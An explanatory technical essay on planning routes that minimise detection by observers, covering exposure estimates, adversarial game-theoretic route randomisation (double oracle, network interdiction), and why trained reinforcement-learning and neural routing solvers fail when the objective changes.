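Zhang and Modiano prove that in networks of this kind, where a shared cause makes failures occur together, the formula never understates a route's danger. But it overstates the danger of some routes more than others, so the planner can still rank them wrongly.

Uncertainty about where an observer stands can cause the opposite error, making the formula underestimate the risk. Suppose the observer is at one of two junctions, with equal probability, and sees everything that passes. The risk at each junction is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.75 for a route through both. The true risk is 1, because the observer must be at one of them. Both errors can occur in ARGUS, which averages the detection chance over an observer's possible positions, one map cell at a time, and then multiplies across cells as if they were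 independent.

The general fix is for the planner to track which observers the route has already passed, along with its current location. It would record "at the bridge, having already passed observers 1 and 4", and would not count either observer again. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics*, study a version of this problem where the aim is to cross as few distinct regions as possible, such as the areas that different sensors cover. In one of their examples, a planner that counts a region at every step returns a route through six regions, while the best route crosses three.

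Search then works again, but on a much bigger map. With $n$ observers there are $2^n$ possible lists, so 20 observers can turn each junction into about a million separate junctions. Thomas and colleagues reduce this number by dropping any partial route whose list includes every observer on the list of another route to the same point. Even so, with 100 overlapping rectangular regions on a small grid, their exact search took several hours on the harder cases. If the regions don't overlap and each is a single connected area, ordinary search is enough. In between, the planner needs to track only the observers it could still meet again, and on a real road map there may be few of them.

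An alert that persists takes fewer copies of the map to represent than one that fades. If passing a certain gate puts later observers on their guard permanently, the planner needs two copies, one calm and one alerted, with higher exposures in the alerted copy. Passing the gate moves the route from the calm copy to the alerted one, and it cannot move back. If the alert fades after ten minutes, the planner needs the calm copy plus an alerted copy for each of the ten minutes after the gate, or eleven in all.

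Planning is harder if the alert began before the trip and the driver can't tell. In *Reachability Under Uncertainty*, Chang and Amir (2012) analyse networks in which a single hidden condition changes the failure chances of many links at once. They prove that finding the most reliable path is then NP-complete, and that the best route to the goal need not begin with the best route to any junction along it. The planner has to keep a separate exposure total for each possible condition, such as alert or calm, and can combine them only at the end. The running time of Chang and Amir's method grows exponentially with the number of conditions, though two would be manageable on a modest map.

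Time of day raises a similar difficulty. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015), a survey, explains that Dijkstra's algorithm still finds the earliest arrival when traffic varies through the day, provided that setting off later never gets a vehicle there sooner. Under that condition, reaching a junction early never delays the final arrival, but it can increase exposure. If an observer leaves the junction at six o'clock, a vehicle that takes the fast road and arrives at five to six may be seen. According to the survey, adding even a constant charge to the travel time on a road makes the time-dependent problem NP-hard, although an adapted contraction hierarchy made negligible errors in practice. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) points out that, under the same condition, a driver who only wants to minimize travel time gains nothing by waiting at a junction. For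 other objectives, the modeller has to decide whether to allow waiting. The direct fix is again to copy the map, with one copy for each minute of the relevant period.

If a vehicle can change speed freely between segments, the planner doesn't need to store its earlier speed, because it can treat each speed on a road as a separate parallel road with its own travel time and exposure. If an observer notices vehicles at a steady rate of $r$ per minute, a vehicle in view for $t$ minutes passes unseen with probability $e^{-rt}$, and its exposure is $rt$. If $r$ were the same on every road, exposure would be proportional to travel time, and the dispatcher's old program would already return the least visible route. The program returns the wrong route because $r$ varies from road to road.

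These repairs also lose part of the advantage of loading a new objective in a second. Customisable planners work with one fixed weight per road. If a road's weight depends on what happened earlier in the trip, the firm has to prepare the enlarged map or go back to slower searches.

### Where the numbers would come from

Every trip in a navigation log supplies a travel time for each segment it covers, but detections are rare. If travel times on a road typically vary by 30 per cent around their average, two or three trips are enough to estimate that average to within about 20 per cent. Estimating a detection risk of 0.01 equally well takes about 2,500 trips along the same road. Even after 300 trips without a detection, a risk of 0.01 is still just about plausible, since the chance of such a record at that risk is 5 per cent. Recognising Route C's advantage over B requires distinguishing risks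 of 0.01 and 0.02 from 0.05, on roads that few vehicles may use.

More trips would help only if each were correctly labelled as detected or undetected. A driver who wasn't stopped may still have been seen, and the observer has no reason to tell the dispatcher's firm. If drivers learned of one detection in ten on every road, the firm's figures would be roughly ten times too low but would still rank the roads correctly. The fraction probably varies by road, though. A road where observers stop every vehicle they see would look worse than one where they only write down number plates, even if the second carried twice the risk.

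Researchers who plan routes for aircraft and military vehicles build risk maps from models of the observer. They usually divide the area into cells, assume where the observers are and how the chance of detection falls with distance, account for hills that block the view, and store one risk value per cell. In ARGUS, detection is certain close to an observer and impossible beyond a maximum range, and its probability follows a smooth curve in between. If several observers cover a cell, the program multiplies their chances of missing the vehicle.

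Such a map can rank routes sensibly and still give meaningless probabilities. If a kilometre of road with a detection risk of 0.2 is divided into 40 cells of 25 metres, each cell should carry a risk of about 0.0056. If each keeps the 0.2, the chance of passing the kilometre unseen drops from 80 per cent to about 1 in 7,500. The cell risk in ARGUS depends on distance from the observer, not on how long the vehicle stays in the cell, so its totals can be inflated in this way. For the safest route, Soares and Grilo report an exposure of 20.28, which by the formula gives less than a one in a hundred million chance of getting through. The 36 per cent chance they report matches one twentieth of that exposure, and the same factor of 20 reconciles the totals and percentages for their other routes. Dividing every total by 20 does not change the order of the routes, but it can change whether a route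 meets a limit of 0.2 set by a commander or dispatcher.

A field exercise with the Portuguese Army showed that the vehicle's control software could load a route from ARGUS. It didn't test whether anyone detected the vehicle, so the percentages come from the same map used to choose the routes. This is a long-standing problem. Hura and McLeod (1993), in *Route Planning Issues for Low Observable Aircraft and Cruise Missiles*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that the Department of Defense typically gave developers no validated threat models, and that buying real air-defence systems and flying enough routes against them was prohibitively expensive. Testing relied mostly on simulation. A program that learns routes by trial and error has the same problem, because it needs an environment in which it can be detected. The reinforcement-learning systems that Scholl and colleagues compared with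 conventional optimisation trained in a simulator, so what they learned about danger came from the simulator's threat model.

Hura and McLeod also worried that developers built detailed route-planning tools around the very accurate threat data they received, when data of that quality were typically unavailable in operation except for fixed strategic sites. The uncertainty about a threat's position could span several miles. Even small errors can matter, because a radar on top of a mountain covers different ground from one at its foot. Commercial routers have no comparable mismatch between development and use, since the vehicles that supply their training data drive the same roads as their users.

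One response is to include uncertainty about the inputs when calculating the risk of detection. Costley, Droge and colleagues (2022), in *Path Planning with Uncertainty for Aircraft Under Threat of Detection*, observe that existing planners treat the radar's position and characteristics, and the aircraft's own position, as known. Their planner calculates how much uncertainty about each could change the chance of detection, and adjusts the path to keep the risk below a threshold. It also produces an "error budget" showing how much each source of uncertainty contributes, so the user can see what further information would be worth having. The method needs an estimate of how wrong each input might be, and for observers who move, that estimate goes out of date quickly. Hura and McLeod found that the aircraft planning systems of their day typically left mobile threats out of the analysis.

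## Planning when the observer responds to the route

An observer who sees the same van on the same road every morning can start waiting there. The planners described so far can't represent this, because they treat the observer's position as independent of the routes they choose, even when that position is uncertain.

Suppose the dispatcher sends a van on the same trip every day and can take either of two roads. Road A takes 30 minutes and road B takes 40. An observer can watch one road at a time, and the dispatcher adds a 60-minute penalty for a trip on the watched road. The observer wants the dispatcher's total of travel time and penalty to be as high as possible.

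| | Observer watches A | Observer watches B |
|---|---|---|
| Van takes A | 90 | 30 |
| Van takes B | 40 | 100 |

If the van always takes A, an observer who knows this watches A, and every trip costs 90. The dispatcher might then update the planner's edge costs from recent experience, to 90 for A and 40 for B. The planner switches to B, the observer follows, and trips cost 100 until the next update. Strictly alternating between A and B also fails once the observer spots the pattern, because the trips then cost 90 and 100 in turn.

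No other pair of edge costs helps, because a planner with one cost per road returns the same road every day until someone changes the costs. That gives the observer time to learn which road it is.

The dispatcher does better by choosing at random. If the van takes A with probability $p$, the average cost is $90p + 40(1-p) = 40 + 50p$ when the observer watches A, and $30p + 100(1-p) = 100 - 70p$ when the observer watches B. Both equal 65 at $p = 1/2$. So if the dispatcher tosses a coin each morning, the average cost is 65 whichever road the observer watches. Any other $p$ lets the observer raise the average above 65.

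A rule that gives each option a probability is called a mixed strategy, and the observer has one too. If the observer watches road A with probability $q$, the dispatcher's average cost is $30 + 60q$ on road A and $100 - 60q$ on road B. At $q = 7/12$, both are again 65. When both sides play these strategies, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Edge costs that describe this observer perfectly would be 65 for both A and B. The planner would presumably break the tie the same way every day, and the observer would soon stop watching the other road. Even exact costs can therefore fail to produce the right plan, because that plan gives a probability for taking each road, while the planner returns a single road.

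The best odds aren't always even. If being watched on B added only 30 minutes, the van should take A one time in three, which would guarantee an average of about 57 minutes. With even odds, the observer could raise the average to 65 minutes by watching A.

If nobody is watching, randomising is slower, since the coin toss averages 35 minutes, against 30 for always taking A. It also protects only against an observer who learns habits. If the observer can see the van set off and reach either road first, the coin toss is useless, and the dispatcher's best choice is A, at 90 minutes.

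### Finding the probabilities on a real map

*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) applies this reasoning to road networks with tens of thousands of junctions. The researchers developed their model with the US Office of Naval Research for supply runs that an enemy tries to disrupt. The paper studies attacks on roads rather than detection as such, but the two-road game fits its model exactly.

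The traveller is called Blue and the opponent Red. Each edge $e$ of the map has three numbers: the time $T(e)$ that Blue needs to cross it, the cost to Red of attacking it, and the penalty $P(e)$ that Blue suffers for crossing it after an attack. Red chooses any set of edges whose attack costs fit within a budget. Blue chooses a route, and neither sees the other's choice first. Blue's total is

$$u = \sum_{e \in \text{route}} \bigl(T(e) + P(e)\,y(e)\bigr),$$

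where $y(e)$ is 1 if Red attacks the edge and 0 otherwise. Blue wants $u$ to be small and Red wants it to be large. In the two-road game, both penalties are 60 and the budget pays for one attack.

For two roads, the table of outcomes has four entries. On a real map, it would need a row for every route and a column for every set of attacks within Red's budget, and both numbers can grow exponentially with the size of the map. Černý and colleagues prove that finding the equilibrium is NP-hard even with a single road, where Blue has no choice to make but Red still has to decide which segments to attack. Suppose three segments cost 4, 3 and 2 to attack and carry penalties of 7, 5 and 3, and the budget is 5. The first segment gives the most penalty per unit of budget, but attacking it adds only 7 and leaves too little budget to attack another. Attacking the other two adds 8. Red's choice is the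 knapsack problem, a standard hard problem about packing the most value into a limited weight. If the attack costs are whole numbers, a table of partial answers solves it, as with the time limits in the previous section.

Blue's side is easier. If Red attacks edge $e$ with probability $r(e)$, crossing it costs Blue on average

$$\ell(e) = T(e) + r(e)\,P(e).$$

These weights are never negative and add up along a route, so Dijkstra's algorithm finds Blue's best reply to any fixed mix of attacks. The old search program therefore becomes one component of the new one.

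The method that joins the two sides is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* in 2003. An "oracle" here is a routine that finds one side's best reply to a fixed strategy of the other. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a short list of routes for Blue and a short list of attack plans for Red.
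2. Solve the small game in which each side may use only its own list. This gives a probability for each listed route and each listed attack plan.
3. Find Blue's best route on the whole map against Red's current mix, by ordinary shortest-path search with the altered costs $\ell(e)$.
4. Find Red's best attack plan against Blue's current mix, by solving a knapsack problem in which each edge is worth its penalty times the probability that Blue uses it.
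5. Add both replies to the lists and return to step 2. Stop when neither reply improves on the current mix by more than a small tolerance.

In the two-road game, suppose the lists start with only "take A" and "watch A". The small game then costs Blue 90. Blue's best reply is to take B, at a cost of 40, so the algorithm adds B to Blue's list. In the second round Blue always takes B, and Red's best reply is to watch B, which costs Blue 100. In the third round both lists are complete. Blue now splits evenly between the roads, and Red watches A with probability seven twelfths. The altered cost of each road is 65, neither player can improve on this, and the algorithm stops.

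With only two roads, the lists end up containing every option. The method saves time on large maps because most routes never enter the lists. McMahan and colleagues tested it on a robot that had to cross a hall at Carnegie Mellon University while an opponent placed a sensor to watch it. The robot couldn't tell when it was in view. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, solving the whole game at once took 8,713 seconds, while the double oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. They point out that when costs are fixed, some non-random policy is always optimal. A system built for fixed costs, whether by search or by reinforcement learning, therefore never needed randomness.

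### Three maps and six budgets

Černý and colleagues tested their program on three trips, using road data from OpenStreetMap. Two are in Southern California, from Miramar to Carlsbad and from Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, and the third is in eastern Ukraine, from Kramatorsk to Niu-York. The largest map has 56,410 junctions. Red's budget ranged from 1 to 6. At 6, the program took about 9 seconds for the Miramar trip, 84 for the Twentynine Palms trip and 3 for the Kramatorsk trip.

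The penalty is 3 for edges marked as bridges and 1 for all others. The paper also reports "throughput", the chance that the vehicle gets through, to make the results easier to read. It uses assumed rather than measured survival probabilities of 0.5 for an attacked bridge and 0.8 for any other attacked edge.

The randomised plans compete with two fixed routes. One is simply the fastest. The other takes account of the threat and tries to reduce the number of attacks on bridges. These are the results at the largest budget:

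| Trip | Fastest route | Fixed threat-aware route | Randomised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad | 3.12% | 10% | about 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad | 1.56% | no improvement possible | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York | 8% | 20.48% | 71% |

On the first trip, 15 of the 54 edges on the fastest route are bridges. Red can attack five of them, so Blue's chance of avoiding all five attacks is $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent. The second trip crosses sparse country where every route passes through a few bottlenecks, so randomising the route helps less. At budgets of 2 to 4, Blue almost never avoids an attack on this trip.

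The middle column matters most for the dispatcher. Replacing minutes with a well-made risk score, as in the previous two sections, would produce something like the threat-aware route. That route beats the fastest route on two of the maps, but the randomised plan's throughput on those maps is 3.5 and 7 times that of the threat-aware route.

The researchers computed the fastest route as a baseline and didn't get it from a trained AI system, so the 3 per cent figure doesn't measure how badly any learned router would fail. They also assumed that Red knows the route, so the fastest route could do much better on a single unexpected trip.

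The 70 per cent figure also needs some caution. In the paper's breakdown of that case, Blue meets no attack 14 per cent of the time and one attacked bridge 86 per cent of the time. This would give a throughput of 57 per cent, still far above that of either fixed route.

Another problem is that the program minimises time plus penalties rather than maximising throughput, so a second attack on the same route counts as much as the first. Suppose Blue uses two routes equally often and Red can attack two bridges. If Red attacks one bridge on each route, the average penalty is 3 and throughput is 50 per cent. If Red attacks two bridges on one route, the average penalty is still 3, but throughput is 62.5 per cent. An opponent trying to maximise penalties therefore has no reason to prefer the first plan, even though it stops more vehicles.

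This may explain an odd result in the tests where Blue prepares for the wrong budget. On the Miramar trip, the plan built for a budget of 6 has a throughput of 70 per cent against that budget but only 57 per cent against a budget of 3. An opponent with a budget of 6 could have copied the attacks of one with a budget of 3, so the throughput figures are probably not the lowest that an opponent could force.

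Misjudging the opponent's budget can greatly reduce throughput, whether the estimate is too low or too high. On the Miramar trip, a plan built for a budget of 1 has a throughput of 35 per cent against a budget of 5, while the correct plan has 73 per cent. On the Ukrainian trip, the same mistake against a budget of 6 cuts throughput from 71 to 42 per cent. A plan built for the strongest opponent reached 57 per cent against a budget of 3, while the correct plan reached 85 per cent.

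### From attacks to detection

Ordinary search works for Blue in this model because penalties add up. Blue's average penalty depends only on how likely Red is to attack each edge, so one number per edge is enough. Time spent in view also adds up. McMahan and colleagues measured how much of their robot's path the sensor covered, so they could use Dijkstra's algorithm. Sightings don't add up this way for a dispatcher who cares only whether anyone sees the van at all, because once the van has been seen, a second sighting makes no difference.

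If there is only one checkpoint, this difference disappears. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995) analyses a traveller who crosses a network while one inspector waits on one edge, with a known chance of detection if they meet. The paper applies this model to drug smuggling in Latin America and the Caribbean. Because the traveller can meet the inspector only once, the chance of detection on a route is the sum, over its edges, of the probability that the inspector is there times the probability of detection there. The paper shows that both sides' best mixed strategies can then be computed in polynomial time, even though the number of routes may be exponential in the size of the network.

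Several hidden sensors make the problem much harder. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study it in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* from the perspective of a defender placing sensors to catch intruders. If the intruder knows where the sensors are, one ordinary search that minimizes exposure gives the best route, as in the previous section. If the defender picks a layout at random and the intruder knows only the probability of each layout, there may be no correct set of edge weights.

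Their example has two stages, each with a left road and a right road. Sensors that never miss cover both left roads half the time and both right roads the other half. A traveller who stays on one side gets through half the time, while one who switches sides is always caught. No set of fixed chances of safe passage, one for each road, can be multiplied to give the right answer for every route. For left-left and right-right to come to one half, all four chances must be above zero, but then left-right would also come to more than zero, when the true figure is zero.

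Finding the traveller's best route against such a defence is NP-hard, so the third step of the double oracle algorithm no longer has a fast search. On small networks, though, approximate edge costs usually lead to the best route. Lin and colleagues averaged each edge's exposure over the possible layouts and took the route with the lowest total. On networks of four to eight junctions, this was the best route in 92.9 per cent of cases. Finding the best route for each layout separately produced a set that included the true best in only 53.8 per cent of cases. When they combined that set with the eight routes that had the lowest average exposure and scored every candidate exactly, they found the best route in 99.2 per cent of cases. All the misses were on eight-junction networks, and there is no guarantee for larger networks.

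### Does the opponent have to be rational?

William T. Smith, a mathematician who teaches at the US Army's sustainment university, argued for randomised supply routes in the army's logistics magazine. In *Contested Logistics*, Smith (2024) points out that an enemy with the same information can also run Dijkstra's algorithm and find the best route. He suggests choosing one of three routes at random before each resupply, with probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent. He thinks copying commercial logistics methods would leave supply chains vulnerable.

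But Smith also doubts the game theory behind the odds. He writes that it assumes rational players, and that German submarine commanders in the Second World War would have been harder to find if they had been less rational.

A traveller who plays the equilibrium mix in a game like the two-road one mostly doesn't need to worry about this. The coin toss has an average cost of 65 whichever road the observer picks, so it doesn't matter how carefully the observer chooses. McMahan and colleagues use the same property to prove that their algorithm is correct. The planner's mix keeps the average cost at or below the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

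Smith's doubt is stronger as a point about missed opportunities. If the observer always watches B, the van could take A every day for 30 minutes, and the coin toss wastes 35 minutes. To exploit that habit, the dispatcher needs a good model of the observer and must accept the risk that the observer changes. Smith's submarine example involves this kind of prediction, because the analysts were trying to guess where particular commanders would go.

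The guarantee depends on the planner's list of what the opponent can do. If an observer can watch both roads at once, every trip carries a penalty of at least 90, and the coin toss averages 95, which is worse than always taking A. The misjudged budgets in the tests by Černý and colleagues are also errors about what the opponent can do. So a planner needs a sound estimate of the opponent's resources more than a theory of how the opponent thinks.

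Smith also warns that a model trained on simulated supply operations, for lack of real data, may amplify whatever bias the simulation contains.

### Learned costs when an opponent changes the map

Data from quiet times can mislead a planner even when the planner can see what the opponent does. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) consider a traveller who sees the checkpoints before choosing a route and knows how much delay each one adds, but must use a trained model to estimate the ordinary travel time on each road. Training can penalise errors in these estimates or, in decision-focused learning, only the extra travel time that results from choosing a worse route.

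The second way often gives better routes, but it can leave the model's estimates badly wrong as long as they rank the routes correctly. Suppose a model estimates 20 minutes for road A and 85 for road B, when the true times are 30 and 40. It chooses A, which is the faster road, so training doesn't correct the estimates. Then a visible checkpoint adds 60 minutes to A. The model now estimates 80 minutes for A and 85 for B, so it still chooses A, which actually takes 90 minutes, while B takes 40.

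Hartmann and Naghizadeh found this effect on a simulated grid of 25 junctions when the true costs were too complicated for the model to learn fully. Decision-focused training gave better routes than ordinary training when no opponent interfered. When an opponent added delays, its excess cost over the best possible route was about 26 per cent higher than that of ordinary training. Their remedy is to include checkpoints in the training examples. Placing these randomly made the excess cost 6 per cent lower than that of ordinary training, and placing them to do the most damage made it 14 per cent lower.

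The remedy didn't always work. On a road network from Anaheim, California, with simulated costs, ordinary training beat every version of decision-focused training against an opponent when the costs were simpler. When the costs were more complicated, every decision-focused version beat ordinary training, and training on the most damaging checkpoints gave the best routes. The remedy also requires records of how much delay earlier checkpoints caused, which a firm that has only planned for speed is unlikely to have.

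## Why a trained policy keeps its old objective

A planner can use new exposure figures in its next search, but a policy doesn't search and may have no input for them, even if the firm has obtained a figure for every road.

Of the three invented routes, A takes 30 minutes with an exposure of 0.685, B takes 40 with 0.208, and C takes 60 with 0.050. A planner that minimises minutes returns A. When the firm replaces each segment's minutes with its exposure, the same planner adds up the new numbers and returns C at the first attempt.

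Now suppose the firm uses a policy from Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best choices afterwards. If the reward is minus the minutes driven, the finished table's entries at the depot are −30 for turning onto A, −40 for B and −60 for C. The policy takes the action with the highest entry, which is A. The table contains no information about exposure, so the policy still takes A after the firm changes its objective.

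### What a learned value leaves out

After each road segment, Q-learning adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the segment and $s'$ is the junction at its end. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards its new target. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards, and is 1 in this example.

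Suppose A's three segments take 10 minutes each. Training gives the last segment an entry of −10, the middle one −20 and the first one −30. The −30 is a total, so any half-hour drive would get the same entry, whether it goes through a tunnel or past a row of cameras. When traffic varies, the entry is also an average, so a road that always takes 30 minutes gets the same number as one that takes 20 or 40 with equal probability. The maximum in the formula removes more information, because each entry reflects only the fastest way to continue. A slower, quieter continuation doesn't affect the entry, much as the precomputed shortcuts left out the back road.

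Someone with a map could subtract neighbouring entries to recover the 10 minutes for each segment. But those figures would still measure travel time rather than risk of detection, and with a map they could run a planner instead. Researchers call Q-learning "model-free" because it doesn't store which state follows which action. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes such methods as data-hungry and poor at generalising to new tasks.

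The firm could change the reward and let the program continue learning. Suppose the new reward is minus 100 times the exposure. The correct totals are then −68.5 for A, −20.8 for B and −5.0 for C. Suppose also that B's segments take 10, 15 and 15 minutes and C's take 20 each. Nothing here is random, so $\alpha$ can be 1.

On the first trip, the program takes A as usual. The first segment now earns −22.3, but the entry for the next segment is still the old −20, so the depot's entry for A becomes −42.3, a meaningless sum of exposure and minutes. This is lower than B's −40, so the program takes B on the second trip. After three trips on B, B's entry reaches the correct −20.8. C's entry is still −60, left over from the old objective, so the program stays on B and never tries C, the best route.

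Reinforcement-learning programs usually avoid this trap by acting at random now and then. If the program picks one of the three routes at random on one trip in ten, it tries C about once in 30 trips. Each trip on C carries the new information back by only one segment, so the program must take C three times before the depot entry for C is right. Switching to C would therefore take about 90 trips, and the van would be exposed to real observers on all of them.

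In this small example, erasing the table would work better than keeping the old values. With every entry at zero, the program tries A, then B, then C, and stays on C from the third trip onwards. On a real city map, however, the program would also have to relearn how to get anywhere.

The scale of the new reward also matters. If the firm had used minus the exposure itself as the reward, A's entry would have risen from −30 towards −0.685, and A would have seemed even better than before compared with the old entries for B and C.

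### A test of the difference in people

Psychologists test for this difference with an experiment called reward revaluation. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) used it to study what people store when they learn a sequence of events. In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games each. In every game, they learned two chains of three pictures, with a larger reward at the end of one chain, and said which starting picture they preferred. Next they saw only the later pictures, and in some games the two rewards had changed places. Finally, they said again which starting picture they preferred.

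The test works because people don't revisit the starting pictures before the final question. It's like letting a routing program practise only the later segments of each route under the new scoring, then asking it to choose a route at the depot. Q-learning adjusts an entry only when the program takes that action, so the depot entries would be unchanged and the program would still choose A. A planner would combine the new rewards with its knowledge of which segment follows which and choose correctly.

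People changed their preferences after the rewards swapped but showed no reliable change in control games where everything stayed the same, so they can't have been relying only on stored values. In other games, the rewards stayed in place but the links between the middle and final pictures swapped. People adjusted to this too, but less. A second experiment, in which people chose their way through the rooms of a castle, showed the same pattern.

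A pure planner would handle both changes equally well, and a pure table of values would handle neither. Momennejad and colleagues attribute the difference to a mixture of planning and the successor representation, a stored forecast of which states usually come later.

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a similar test with 520 people, who moved through a virtual bar or apartment with ten states. The gap was wider among the 130 low-risk drinkers who used the apartment. Compared with a control condition where the best path stayed the same, they were far more likely to switch paths when a reward changed, but no more likely when the connections between states changed. The best-fitting models of their choices included a model-free part. In the bar, both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely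 more on model-free values.

These people coped with new rewards but not with new connections, which is further evidence that a learner's success with one kind of change is a poor predictor of its success with the other.

But the dispatcher's change is larger than the one in these experiments. The experimenters moved amounts of the same reward between a few places, and participants saw the new amounts themselves. The dispatcher needs a new score for every road, and drivers rarely find out when someone has seen them.

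### How a neural routing solver learns

Practical routing policies are usually neural networks rather than tables, and many of them solve a harder problem than finding a route to one destination. In the capacity-constrained vehicle routing problem, vans leave a depot to serve perhaps 100 customers. Customers' orders vary in size, each van has a limited capacity, and the aim is to minimise the total distance. Finding an exact solution takes too much computation, so conventional programs search for a good one.

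A neural routing solver produces a solution directly. *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. An encoder network turns each customer's details into a list of numbers. A decoder network takes these lists and the route so far, and gives each unvisited customer a probability of being the next stop. The program picks one, adds it to the route and repeats until the route includes every customer. It blocks any choice that would break a rule, such as a customer whose order no longer fits in the van.

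Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, define the reward for solvers of this type as minus the cost of the finished tour. The solver gets no score for individual stops. Training then uses a method called REINFORCE, for which *From Comparison to Selection* (2026) gives the formula

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(R(a,x) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\bigr].$$

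Here $x$ is a delivery problem, $a$ is the sequence of stops, $R$ is minus the total length, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $b$ is a baseline, a typical reward for that problem. Suppose the network produces two solutions to the same problem, with lengths of 16 and 18, and the baseline is their average reward, −17. The shorter solution is better than the baseline by 1, so training adjusts the weights to make each of its choices more probable. The longer one is worse by 1, so its choices become less probable. Training repeats this over millions of problems.

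The objective appears in this formula only as $R$, which nobody computes after training. The trained network is a set of weights that turn customers and partial routes into probabilities, so it has no cost column that an engineer could replace to reduce exposure.

Many solvers take customers as points on a flat map and compute distances from their positions. An engineer generally can't give these solvers exposures instead, because no arrangement of points would reproduce them. If every pair among four customers had the same exposure, for example, the map would need four points that are all equally far apart, which is impossible on a plane. Some networks take a table of distances, which the engineer could fill with exposures. That would turn the objective shift into an input shift, and the result would depend on how closely the exposures resembled the distances used in training.

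These solvers are very good at the original objective. On problems with 100 customers, the solver in *Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (2026) produced routes about 0.8 per cent longer than those of PyVRP, a conventional solver. It took 14 seconds, compared with about 21 minutes for PyVRP. When customers also had delivery windows, the gap in route length was 2.1 per cent.

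### What happens outside the training range

Luo and colleagues tested nine published solvers on a change in van capacity, which appears much smaller than a change of objective. The solvers had trained on problems with 100 customers, an average order of 5 and a van capacity of 50. The researchers created seven sets of 10,000 problems that differed only in capacity, from 10, where a van can serve about two customers, to 500, where one van can usually serve everyone. They measured how much longer each solver's routes were than those of HGS, a strong conventional program. The results below cover four of the nine solvers and a network that Luo and colleagues trained on capacities from 10 to 500.

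| Solver | Capacity 10 | Capacity 50 | Capacity 200 | Capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 20.26% | 3.66% | 22.45% | 34.12% |
| MDAM | 7.47% | 5.38% | 21.13% | 23.91% |
| BQ | 18.02% | 3.25% | 4.53% | 8.16% |
| LEHD | 36.56% | 4.22% | 4.18% | 6.82% |
| Trained on 10 to 500 | 1.54% | 3.82% | 1.49% | 0.87% |

POMO did worst at capacity 500. One van can then serve every customer, so the task is nearly the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest single tour. A version of POMO trained on that problem had a gap of only 2.5 per cent at capacity 500. At capacity 10, a version trained on routes that don't return to the depot had a gap of 1.9 per cent. The network design could therefore handle both extremes. POMO failed because training at capacity 50 had fitted it to trips of about ten stops.

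The loss in performance also varies between designs. LEHD performed fairly well with large vans and very badly with small ones, while MDAM showed the opposite pattern. A firm could not have predicted this from the two designs' similar results at capacity 50.

This experiment changed only a constraint, the vans' capacity. The objective was still to find the shortest set of routes, so the experiment doesn't measure how badly a solver fails when the user wants something else. The same is largely true of *URS* (2025), where a single solver faced 55 unfamiliar problem variants and had gaps of up to 48 per cent. Still, the capacity result is a reason to think a solver is less likely to do well under a new objective. A solver normally receives information about a van's load and can respond to it, at least in principle, but it receives no information that the user has stopped caring about distance.

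### Changing the objective itself

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *JPDS-NN*, a study of route planning for several vehicles working the fields of a farm. They trained the same network design separately for three objectives: total distance, the time taken by the slowest vehicle, and total fuel. They also ran a genetic algorithm, which searches by combining and altering good solutions, for each objective. They then scored every version on all three measures across 7,500 test scenarios.

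| Method and its objective | Distance | Longest time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, distance | 5,701 m | 8,853 s | 91.9 L |
| Network, time | 10,942 m | 3,928 s | 93.4 L |
| Network, fuel | 6,353 m | 8,101 s | 70.3 L |
| Genetic algorithm, distance | 15,934 m | 7,144 s | 107.4 L |
| Genetic algorithm, time | 21,186 m | 4,178 s | 108.6 L |
| Genetic algorithm, fuel | 18,351 m | 8,559 s | 85.3 L |

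Fan and colleagues mainly compare the network and the genetic algorithm under the same objective, where the network always performs better. The network also takes about 0.1 seconds per plan, while the genetic algorithm takes 14 seconds.

By the same figures, if a farm trained its network for distance and later wanted to save fuel, the network's plans would use 31 per cent more fuel than those of a network trained for fuel. If the farm instead wanted to finish early, its slowest vehicle would take 2.25 times as long as it would under a network trained for time.

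In both cases, the farm would do better with the genetic algorithm. When set to minimise fuel, it finds a route that uses 85.3 litres, compared with 91.9 for the distance-trained network's route. When set to minimise time, it finds a route that takes less than half as long as the network's. Although it is the weaker method, it does better here because the user can give it the new objective, which requires a wait of 14 seconds.

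These figures probably understate the problem for a dispatcher who wants to avoid being seen. Shorter routes tend to use less fuel, so the old and new objectives overlap. The fuel network's reward also included a distance term throughout training, which made the two networks more alike. Speed and concealment can conflict much more strongly. On the invented routes, a policy that keeps choosing A makes detection ten times as likely as it would be on C.

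### The cost of training again

Luo and colleagues largely fixed the capacity problem by changing the training. Their network learned from a million problems with solutions from HGS, going through the whole set 40 times on a single graphics card. Drawing capacities from the full range cut the average gap from 10.8 to 2.4 per cent. Adding separate sections of the network for small, medium and large capacities reduced it to 1.9 per cent.

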